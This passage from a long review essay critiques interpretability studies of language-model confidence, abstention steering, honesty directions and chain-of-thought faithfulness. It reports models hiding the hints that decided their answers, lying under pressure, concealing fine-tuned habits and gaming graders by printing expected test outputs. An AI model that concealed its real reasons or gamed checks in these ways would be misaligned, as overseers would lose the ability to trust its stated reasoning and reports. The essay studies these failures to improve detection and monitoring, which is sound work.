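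gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC measures how well confidence separates the answers the model keeps from those it withdraws, and the second measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives both AUROCs for four models on SimpleQA, with verbal confidence measured using the ten labels. None of the models wrote a chain of thought.

| | Verbal: correctness | Verbal: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
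|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The ratings barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they separate kept answers from withdrawn ones fairly well. Token probability predicts correctness better than the ratings do in all four models, and its AUROCs for correctness and abstention are closer together. The contrast between token probability and the ratings is weakest in GPT-4o, where the gap between the two AUROCs is nearly as large for token probability as for the labels, and token probability also predicts abstention better than the labels do. GPT-4o's numeric ratings show the contrast more clearly, with a gap of 0.24.

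The average gap for verbal confidence was +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. The average gap for token probability, over 23 combinations, was not reliably different from zero. Kumaran's standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option. The gap for verbal confidence remained without this warning, even though removing it cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

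It also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations with models that do write a chain of thought. But the comparison with token probability is weaker in these models, because the answer is usually settled by the end of the chain, so its probability is close to 1. On the easier benchmarks, Kumaran therefore cut the chain off at 95% of its length and asked the model for its current answer. Even then, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For a reasoning model, verbal confidence may well be the best simple measure of correctness, although it is a better measure of whether the model will keep its answer.

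### An honest rating can have a gap too

A gap can occur even when a rating is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness, so a gap alone does not show that the rating measures something else. Suppose a model rates half of its answers at 70% and half at 30%, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are right. If the model withdraws every answer rated 30%, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some low-rated answers are right and some high-rated ones are wrong, which leaves a gap of +0.30.

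Kumaran recognises the problem and compares two accounts of where the rating comes from. In both, the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the first, the rating is evidence about correctness plus noise. In the second, it also includes a component that influences the decision but is unrelated to correctness.

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran treats calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence and removes the part of each rating that it linearly predicts:

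residual = rating − (a + b × token probability)

Under the first account, Kumaran expects the residual to predict neither abstention nor correctness; under the second, it should predict only abstention. Across the eight model-benchmark combinations without a chain of thought, the residual of the label ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. Kumaran also reversed the subtraction, removing from token probability what the rating predicts, and the remainder still predicted both outcomes, with median AUROCs of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that the second account is right and that verbal confidence mainly expresses a readiness to commit.

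The data support the result, but the argument for the second account is flawed because the first account predicts the same result. As Kumaran states the first account, the model compares the whole rating, including noise, with the threshold. Noise that lowers an answer's rating therefore makes the model more likely to withdraw that answer. The residual noise should then predict abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. It would predict neither only if the noise entered when the model stated its rating and did not affect the decision.

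The analysis therefore rules out one explanation, in which the rating is a garbled report of the evidence behind token probability and the decision depends on that evidence alone. Two explanations remain. The model may have a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness, or it may use a poor estimate of correctness, distorted by something like the familiarity of a name, both to rate its answer and to decide whether to keep it. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness would still count as confidence. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer would help to separate these explanations, since a higher penalty should make a model less ready to commit without changing how likely its answer is to be right. If the higher penalty also lowered the stated rating, the rating would be measuring readiness.

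Kumaran also argues from the combinations in which the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher residuals than right ones. The subtraction itself probably causes some of this reversal. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, subtracting a multiple of the token probability leaves little except the token probability with its sign reversed. The most extreme case is Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, where 98.6% of the ratings were 100. Token probability predicted correctness there with an AUROC of 0.80, and the residual scored 0.215, close to the 0.20 that a full reversal would give. Kumaran flags this combination as uninformative, but a milder version of the effect could occur in any model that favours one or two labels. The effect would also lower the AUROC for abstention,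 so it cannot explain why the residual predicts abstention.

### What the activations contain

Both token probability and verbal confidence are linearly decodable. Kumaran and colleagues fitted linear probes to Gemma 3's activations at the last token before its answer. At the best layer, the probes explained 58% of the variation in calibrated token probability and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. The activations predicted each measure far better than the two measures predicted each other, so the model carries more information about its confidence at this point than either measure captures. The activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

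Kumaran looked at the token immediately after the answer, from which the model later draws its verbal rating, according to earlier experiments. Gemma 4 answered about 2,000 SimpleQA questions, and at each layer Kumaran trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later withdraw it. The correctness probe levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.66, no better than the three confidence measures combined. The withdrawal probe reached 0.94, about 0.12 above the confidence measures. In Gemma 3, the best scores were 0.64 for correctness and 0.95 for withdrawal.

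These probes detect more than question difficulty. Their best scores in Gemma 4 were 0.53 for correctness and 0.68 for the decision at the last token of the question, before the options and the answer. Most of the signal appears only once the model has processed the options and its own answer.

The activations come from a prompt that does not mention abstaining, and Kumaran takes this as evidence that the model is already prepared to commit or abstain. A more cautious reading is possible because the request to commit or abstain has the same wording every time, so differences between decisions must come from the question and answer, which the model has already read. The probe shows that the features behind the later decision are linearly represented, but not that the model has decided before being asked.

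Kumaran's strongest evidence for a ready-made decision is that the activations form two separate clusters along the probe's direction. The smaller cluster holds 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model withdrew. But Kumaran appears to have plotted these clusters using a probe fitted on the same answers. With about 2,000 examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe can often split its training examples into two separate groups whether or not the model does.

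Gemma 4 withdrew 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, so even a monitor that predicted these withdrawals perfectly would be a very poor error detector, flagging wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. The correctness probe is also weak here compared with the best probes for correctness during reasoning, but it is at least designed to predict whether an answer is right.

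The two probes' weight vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. This fits the idea that the model represents correctness and the decision separately, but adds little support for it. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. A probe that reaches only 0.66 also probably has noisy weights, which would push the measured similarity towards zero even if the underlying directions were similar.

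### Steering a model to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether changing the activations changes the decision. They gave Gemma 3 four answers to choose from and a fifth option to abstain, and they sorted its responses by a margin,

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

where C₁ to C₄ are the calibrated probabilities of the four answers and C₅ is that of abstaining. They took 25 responses with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of them correct answers, and balanced the two groups so that neither favoured a particular option number. The steering vector is the mean difference between the groups at the last token of the prompt. On 500 other questions, they added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time, with a length of up to 6% of the activation's own.

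Without steering, Gemma 3 abstained on about 28% of the questions. At the strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40, subtracting the vector raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The vector mostly changed how many questions the model answered and only slightly improved its choice of which ones to answer.

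Kumaran and colleagues call this causal evidence that the model uses confidence to decide. However, the two groups behind their vector also differ in how close the model came to abstaining. Calibrated confidence averaged 0.29 for the answer and 0.27 for abstaining in the low-margin group, compared with 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-margin group. The vector therefore points from answers the model almost withheld to answers it clearly preferred to abstaining. Adding it should reduce abstention whether or not it represents an estimate of correctness.

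They also used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, to estimate how the vector works. About 67% of the effect went through a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% through a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first figure to 71%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift in probability is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma 3 always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when C₅ was higher than the other four. Any vector that made it abstain would have to move probability to the fifth option, however the vector worked.

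In the later study, Kumaran removed part of this problem by building the vectors from the first phase, in which abstaining was not an option. One vector is the mean difference between Gemma 4's activations for answers with high and low verbal confidence, and the other does the same for token probability. At the layers that best predicted the decision, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran then removed the part of each vector that lies along the other. For the verbal vector v and the token-probability vector u, scaled to length 1, the calculation is

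v′ = v − (v · u) u

The result, v′, is perpendicular to u. Kumaran scaled it to 12% of the activation's length and added or subtracted it at the last token of the prompt that asks the model to commit or abstain. On 200 held-out questions, pushing towards low verbal confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The token-probability vector, with its verbal part removed, also changed how often the model abstained.

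The part of verbal confidence that token probability doesn't share can influence the decision. This result comes from one model, because in Gemma 3 the two vectors had a similarity of about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, too high to separate them usefully. Neither study describes a comparison with random vectors of the same size, which matters for abstention because adding almost any vector may switch the model's response when two responses are about equally likely.

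### Steering towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) included random vectors in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Their paper is mainly about the difference between detecting a property and changing it, but in one experiment they steered three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters towards abstaining on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA benchmark. Each model could say "I don't know". For each question, it gave one answer by always choosing the most probable token and five more by sampling tokens at random.

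Another measure of confidence is how consistent the model's repeated answers are. Sadeghi and Becker call a wrong answer an uncertain error if none of the six answers was correct and the first answer came up again in at most two of the other five. They call it a confident error if the first answer came up again in at least four.

Their steering vector for "unknown" is the mean activation for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the mean for questions with at least one. They chose its strength based on its side effects, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and adjusted the random vector to have the same side effects. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the share of answers that became abstentions.

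| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" vector | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" vector | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" vector | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The "unknown" vector has a much larger effect than a random one, so its direction matters. It also removes few correct answers. But it has little effect on confident errors, which a user is least likely to catch by asking the model again. Confident errors outnumber uncertain ones by 259 to 180 in Llama and 576 to 328 in Gemma.

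Stronger random vectors also turned errors into abstentions, and far more of these errors were uncertain than confident. Part of the pattern therefore reflects how easily uncertain answers change, and is only weak evidence of what the vector represents.

Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even where the model could produce the right one. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where the first answer was wrong but at least one of five randomly sampled answers was correct. The "unknown" vector corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while the random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so these differences could easily be due to chance. There is also no obvious reason why steering towards "unknown" would supply a fact. The result mainly rules out the hope that making the model more cautious would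 also bring out correct answers it could already produce.

The vector's name is also misleading. The group of questions with no correct answer among the six includes those on which the model abstained, and the models abstained on most of PopQA. Abstentions made up 82% of this group in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the vector mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. They did not test a vector that excluded abstentions, which would show whether it also separates questions the model will answer wrongly from those it will answer correctly.

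### A causal direction with the wrong label

A mean-difference vector contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of examples. When researchers sort answers by confidence, they also sort them by how ready the model is to give them. If they then test the vector by counting abstentions, a vector for readiness will pass as easily as one for confidence. The test can show that the direction has a causal effect, but the confidence label still depends on how they sorted the examples.

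When a probe detects a correlated property such as answer length, steering usually exposes the mistake, because adding a length vector changes the length of the answer. Here we would expect the same change in behaviour from the intended property and the correlated one, so a successful steering experiment makes the wrong label look better supported.

To separate confidence in an answer from readiness to answer, researchers could, for example, apply Kumaran and colleagues' vector to questions with no option to abstain. If the vector represents confidence in the answer, the probability of the model's chosen answer should rise relative to the other three. If it represents readiness to answer, it should have no effect, because the model can't abstain. In the original experiment, a rise in the probability of the four answers is hard to interpret because the five probabilities add up to 1, so lowering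 the probability of abstaining raises the total for the four answers.

Another test would be to ask the steered model to rate its confidence. Adding a confidence vector should raise the rating and make the model less likely to recheck its work or switch to a suggested alternative. The three steering experiments used short factual answers without a chain of thought, so they don't show whether such a vector affects how a model judges its own reasoning. A vector that passed all these tests would still represent only how confident the model is. A developer could use it to catch errors only if activations along it also separated right answers from wrong ones. Without a chain of thought, token probability already does this better than the model's stated rating.

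## Whether the stated reasoning is honest

Honesty here can mean truth, sincerity or faithfulness. A statement is true if it matches the world, and sincere if it matches what the speaker believes. An account of one's reasons is faithful if it discloses what actually led to the conclusion. Suppose a student copies a correct answer from a neighbour she trusts, then writes a derivation of it for the teacher. Her answer is true and sincere, but the derivation is not a faithful account of how she got it.

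Language models can do the same. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, but never mentioned a hint in its chain of thought. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on hints that its explanations left out.

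This also happens without special training. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) describe an algebra problem that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, choosing option E. When they added a hint towards the correct option, B, the model wrote a neat derivation of B that didn't mention the hint, and a reader who saw only the derivation would have no reason to doubt it.

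To check whether a model is sincere, researchers have to know what it believes, whereas the studies of correctness could check truth against the world. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to lie and test whether it contradicts the beliefs it states without that pressure. The test therefore measures honesty separately from whether the model's beliefs are true. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

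A model's beliefs are harder to establish when developers have trained it to assert something false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have changed its belief, or learned the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) argues that this makes many lie-detection results, both positive and negative, hard to interpret. The paper surveys seven families of specially trained models and finds that most showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

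### A direction for sincerity

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that steering a model along a single direction makes it more honest in several quite different settings. They extracted the direction from 50 scenarios. In each one, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. An affected user then asks about the mistake. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

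The researchers averaged the activations over each response, fitted a linear probe to separate honest responses from dishonest ones, and used the probe's weights as the direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, these weights have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference between the mean activations of honest and dishonest responses, so it matters little which of the two is used as the direction.

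They steered in three ways. The simplest adds the same vector to every token's activation. The second changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here v is the unit direction, ρ = v · h is the token's reading along it, m is the boundary, and s is a target on the honest side. For example, if m = 0 and s = 5, a reading of −2 increases by 7, and a reading of 1 does not change. The third method reflects readings across the boundary, so a reading just below the boundary hardly changes.

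The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column is an AI judge's honesty rating, from 0 to 100, on 112 new scenarios in which the model was told to deflect. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, measures how much the steering reduces general ability.

| | Honesty in new scenarios | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
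| Move to a target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Moving tokens to a target gave the best MASK score but lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, because many activations from ordinary exam questions also lie on the "dishonest" side of the boundary. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. Reflection kept most of the MASK gain and lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points, so the damage to the model's performance does not explain the gain in honesty.

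### How far the honesty direction transfers

Herbster and colleagues applied the direction from their scenarios to dishonesty with other causes. In one test, AI agents played Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive their crewmates to win. Steering the two impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The researchers attribute the whole change to honesty because they think neither method measurably harms ability. But the target method caused a 16-point loss on MMLU, and impostors who play badly also lose, so the 80% from reflection is a safer figure for the effect of honesty.

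Another test used AuditBench, a set of models that researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden habit and not to admit it. An AI investigator tries to discover the habit and can get answers from a steered copy of the model. It succeeded in 83–91% of cases with the new direction, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty steering. The poor result with the benchmark's steering suggests that an arbitrary disturbance would not be enough. But the score counts any discovery of the habit, even if the model never admits it, so a steered model may simply have displayed its habit more openly.

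The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour far beyond the topic of the training. The model's honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty direction extracted before this training raised it to 79.4%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had not rotated the direction, but the result doesn't establish this, because a vector that points only partly the right way can still steer the model. Steering also reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%, so the model still often behaved badly even when it was more honest.

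Lie detection has generalised less easily. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise other models' lies. In unfamiliar settings, these detectors barely beat models that had a suitable prompt but no such training. The detectors were not linear probes, so the result is consistent with a shared direction, but it shows that good performance on one collection of lies is weak evidence of good performance on another.

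Earlier attempts to steer honesty were also disappointing. Herbster and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic evaluation in which steering reduced dishonesty by about 15%. When they tested their own steering on MASK, dishonest answers fell by 60%, from 46.4% of answers to 18.8%. They attribute much of the difference to better training examples and a better choice of layer. Each of their examples involves one specific fact that the model could disclose, and they count leaving it out as dishonest. They also tried every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 26 of 80 in Llama, but layer 32 of 64 in a Qwen model.

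The explanation is plausible. The table shows that the alternative, selective steering, cannot account for most of the improvement, since adding the same vector everywhere already reaches 77.1%. But the comparison with earlier work changes both the examples and the layer, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It may represent the instruction to deflect, since the paired prompts differ in whether they include it. When the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, the honesty rating rose from 24 to about 40, compared with 62–77 when they also steered the prompt. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the instruction before the model begins its answer, as the researchers suggest.

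An instruction cannot explain both results, because in AuditBench the concealment came from training. A direction for concealing something, whatever the motive, would fit both. Concealment overlaps with insincerity, but a person who openly refuses to reveal a secret is concealing it without being insincere. The tests also compare steering along the direction with no steering, rather than with random vectors of the same size, so we don't know how much of each gain is specific to the direction.

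### Planting the cause of an answer

A sincere model may still give the wrong reasons for its answer. Researchers need to know the real reasons to check this, so they usually plant one. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, which is wrong. If the model chooses C with the remark and another option without it, the remark probably determined the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

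Cue acknowledgment is easy to count, but it can overstate or understate faithfulness. A model can mention a hint that had no influence on its answer, or omit a hint but otherwise describe its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint is often incomplete, not unfaithful, because it compresses a large computation into a short text. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they had room to write more.

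*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint often biases the reasoning as the model writes it, and that the text is more than a justification written after the fact. Mentioning the hint may not help the model reach an answer, so the model leaves it out, but the steps it does write may still contribute to the answer.

These objections weaken the inference that an account is false because it leaves out the hint. But the omission still matters, because someone who relies on the text to oversee the model misses a decisive influence. Unfaithfulness also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports it on ordinary pairs of questions, at rates from 5.3% to 16.3% in three leading models of the time. Planted hints are useful mainly because they provide a known cause. They cannot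 reveal other forms of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning written after the model's answer is already determined. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that this form is common.

### Steering a model to mention the hint

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) found that linear probes could partly detect faithfulness in the middle and late layers of reasoning models. Steering had encouraging results, making up to 46% of the unfaithful chains faithful with side effects below 5%. Steering vectors built from artificial examples worked about as well as those built from the model's own text.

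Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how far such results extend. They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and four hints, each pointing to a wrong option:

- an opinion from a Stanford professor
- an answer in a block of metadata
- a hint about how to exploit the program that grades the answer
- a tip from an insider who obtained the answer unethically

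The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The researchers tried all four hints on GPQA but only the professor's opinion on MMLU and BBH. Their main vector is the mean difference between chains that mention the hint and chains that don't. They added it at every token the model generated and used another language model to judge whether each chain mentioned the hint.

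Their measure compares the same questions with and without steering:

change = (converted − regressed) / n

A chain converts if it mentions the hint only with steering, and regresses if it mentions the hint only without steering. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 12B had 139 GPQA test questions. About 31 chains (22%) converted and about 22 (16%) regressed, a net gain of about 9 chains, or 6 percentage points.

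The subtraction matters because steering rewrites the whole chain of thought, so some mentions will appear or disappear by chance. Before steering, 55% of these chains mentioned the hint and about 63 chains did not. If we counted only the mentions gained, steering would appear to have fixed about half of those 63. Occhipinti and colleagues' 46% is this kind of rate. They report lost mentions separately and found few, so their result may be much better than this example, but the two headline figures are not comparable.

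Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B. The table gives that model's results for the professor's opinion, in percentage points with 90% confidence intervals.

| | Converted | Regressed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29 | 3 | +26 (±7) |
| BBH | 13 | 3 | +10 (±5) |
| GPQA | 22 | 16 | +6 (±9) |

On MMLU, conversions outnumber regressions by about ten to one, which random rewriting cannot easily explain. On GPQA, the interval for this hint includes zero. Across all four hints on GPQA, the average change was +7 points in Gemma 3 12B, +1 in Qwen3.5-9B and −1 in Gemma 3 4B. Only one model showed a clear effect, so we can't tell whether size, training or something else made the difference.

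Garbled chains became slightly more common in all three models. Accuracy changed little in most settings but fell by 7 points in Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, where the vector had its largest effect. Neither measure would show whether the vector simply makes the model write more. This is worth checking because Zaman and Srivastava found that longer chains mention hints more often.

### Disclosing the hint or only discussing it

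A vector could make the model mention the hint more often by drawing attention to it and increasing reliance on it, without making the model more open about its reasons. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by measuring hidden cue use, the share of chains choosing the hinted option that do not mention the hint. On MMLU, steering Gemma 3 12B reduced hidden cue use from 31% to 5%. The share of all answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, so greater reliance cannot explain the result.

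This is the best evidence that steering can make an explanation more complete, though it rests on few cases. Of 160 questions, about 51 ended in the hinted option before steering and 56 afterwards, while hidden use fell from about 16 chains to 3. The measure also treats every choice of the hinted option as a case of following the hint. This is usually reasonable, because the hinted option accounted for 76–87% of all errors, far more than chance would produce. On BBH, hidden use fell from 33% to 23%, and on GPQA, with the same hint, only from 39% to 37%.

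The same figures also suggest that the vector makes the model discuss the hint whether or not the hint determined the answer. On MMLU, the number of chains that mentioned the hint rose by about 43, and about 25 of that increase came from chains that did not choose the hinted option. Some of those mentions may still be honest, for instance if the model wrote that it had considered the professor's opinion and rejected it.

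Nguyen and colleagues' results with another vector support the same conclusion. They optimised this vector to make the model write that it would consider the hints in the problem, without naming any particular hint. It worked about as well as the vector built from real chains. As they argue, this shows that the effect does not depend on a specific cue. But a general tendency to talk about hints would produce the same result, and it would not make a model reveal other reasons it hides. Applying the vectors to unfaithful chains without a planted hint, like those that Arcuschin and colleagues collected, would show whether the vectors make the stated reasoning more honest or only make the model talk about hints.

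### Vectors that transfer without sharing a direction

The vectors transferred widely where steering worked. A vector built from one hint usually had about the same effect on another hint as a vector built for that hint. Transfer across datasets was similar. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors from MMLU and BBH did not help on their own datasets but increased acknowledgment on GPQA.

Where the researchers applied a vector therefore mattered more than where it came from. Across hints, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the vector built for the test hint, but at only 0.11 with its own effect on the hint it came from. The 0.87 figure is too high because both effects were measured on the same questions. It fell to 0.41 when Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, partly because smaller samples are noisier.

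Several directions can evidently lead to the same behaviour, so successful transfer does not show that all the vectors contain one direction for faithfulness. For the professor's opinion on GPQA, the vectors from real and artificial chains are similar in Gemma 3 12B, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, but the two optimised vectors are almost perpendicular to both. All four vectors still raised acknowledgment by 24–28 points on MMLU.

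Probe AUROC did not predict where steering would work. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the hint about the grader had the highest AUROC, 0.66, but the smallest steering effect, +1 point. The insider's tip had an AUROC of 0.64 and an effect of +18 points. This is weak evidence that detection and steering are unrelated, since all four AUROCs lie between 0.61 and 0.66, a range so narrow that it could easily hide a relationship. Across datasets in the same model, the steering effect did rise with AUROC, from +6 at 0.61 to +10 at 0.68 and +26 at 0.75. But probes averaged 0.89 on MMLU in Qwen3.5-9B, where steering did almost nothing.

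The probes overfitted, separating their training examples perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues also used the test results to choose each vector's layer, so an apparent difference between two hints may be due to a difference between layers.

### Unfaithful explanations of right and wrong answers

Probes for unfaithfulness face a further confound, because models explain wrong answers unfaithfully much more often than right ones. Angdembay and colleagues studied a benchmark of about 1,300 human-labelled chains of thought from four models. The annotators judged 233 of 514 explanations of wrong answers unfaithful (45%), compared with 107 of 789 explanations of right answers (14%). Predicting unfaithfulness whenever the answer is wrong gives an AUROC of 0.70, without using any information about the reasoning.

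This beat or equalled every other automatic measure tested except a language model judge, which reached 0.78. The judge did much better on right answers (0.83) than on wrong ones (0.68). On wrong answers, no other measure was detectably better than chance.

One popular measure even tended to rate unfaithful explanations as more faithful than faithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.35. It removes steps from the chain and checks whether the answer becomes less probable, on the theory that an answer depends on its real reasons. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while an invented justification provides only one way to reach its answer.

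They therefore trained separate probes for right and wrong answers. The probes detected unfaithfulness on wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B and on right answers in Qwen 2.5 7B. The study found no direction that worked for both kinds. The human label may cover two different properties with nothing else in common, such as a justification written for an answer the model already had and an error whose stated cause is not the real one.

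Transfer from artificial examples was also uneven. The researchers instructed seven models to give an answer first and then justify it, but probes trained on these chains failed to predict the human labels for either right or wrong answers. Probes trained on answers that changed because of an unmentioned hint transferred, but only to wrong answers and only for some models and data sources. These results partly support using planted hints as a stand-in for naturally occurring unfaithfulness, and they caution against using models that are told to act unfaithfully. Angdembay and colleagues accept a causal claim only if steering along a probe's direction works better than steering along random directions, and they describe their own causal evidence as weak.

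Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) include a comparison with random directions in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They consider a reasoning step faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes to the output. They tested both conditions on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security holes in code. Probes detected whether the model's text included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with AUROCs of 0.84–0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

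To test causation, Li and colleagues replaced each activation's component along the probe's direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 programs, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. It also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that had one. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034. This borderline evidence suggests that the stated step had something to do with the verdict, which is closer to faithfulness than a mention of a hint. But the direction represents a topic of the reasoning, the identification of a vulnerability, rather than the faithfulness of the whole account.

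Li and colleagues had less success with factual questions that included a hint from an authority, similar to the professor's opinion. They tried seven methods, including a search for a direction, but none isolated a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. The mechanism may be spread over many parts of the model, or the methods may have missed a compact one.

### Faithfulness to a document

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, study faithfulness to a source rather than to one's own reasons. A summary is faithful in this sense if it reports a document's claims, even false ones. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for a central claim, which the model agreed with in one version and disagreed with in the other.

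Every model trained to be safe and helpful summarized claims less faithfully when it disagreed with them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 26 percentage points without a chain of thought and 41 with one. Some models reversed the claim with no notice to the reader. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the chain of thought discussed only the structure or style of the summary and never the truth of the claim, so a reader could not see why the model had changed the claim.

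Zahraei and colleagues found that the activation difference between the two versions was nearly one-dimensional at layer 30 of Gemma 3 27B. Removing that dimension corrected 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries in a set of 30 safety-related documents. Steering along the corresponding direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. This direction would be a strong candidate for a faithfulness direction by the usual standards of steering.

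The researchers reject that name and call it an override direction. When they translated the direction into the words it favours, they found language that attributes a claim to its source at one end and language that introduces an objection at the other. Their method of finding it also gives reason for caution, because the two groups of activations came from documents that the model agreed or disagreed with, and a faithful summary was the right response to both. The direction may therefore represent the model's disagreement with the claim, which triggers the unfaithful summary.

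If the direction represents disagreement with a claim, removing it could change the model's behaviour by removing a trigger for unfaithful summaries. But a model can disagree with a claim and still report it accurately, so a monitor that reads the direction would flag faithful summaries as well as unfaithful ones.

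## Reliance on shortcuts and memory

A shortcut is a way of reaching the answer that would fail if some feature of the problem changed, even though a sound method would work just as well after the change. For instance, a model may solve a well-known word problem but fail when its names and numbers are changed.

Researchers often conflate three kinds of shortcut. In recall, the model repeats an answer or solution from its training instead of working it out. In belief bias, it judges an argument by whether the conclusion is believable. In a grader-directed shortcut, it satisfies the check on its work instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that only prints the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. A direction that detects one of these does not necessarily detect the others. Recall is often the right method, because some questions, such as who wrote a novel, can't be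 answered by reasoning alone.

### A direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controls whether a model reasons or relies on memory. To find this direction, they took the activation at the last token of each question, before the model generated any text, and subtracted the mean for memory questions from the mean for reasoning questions.

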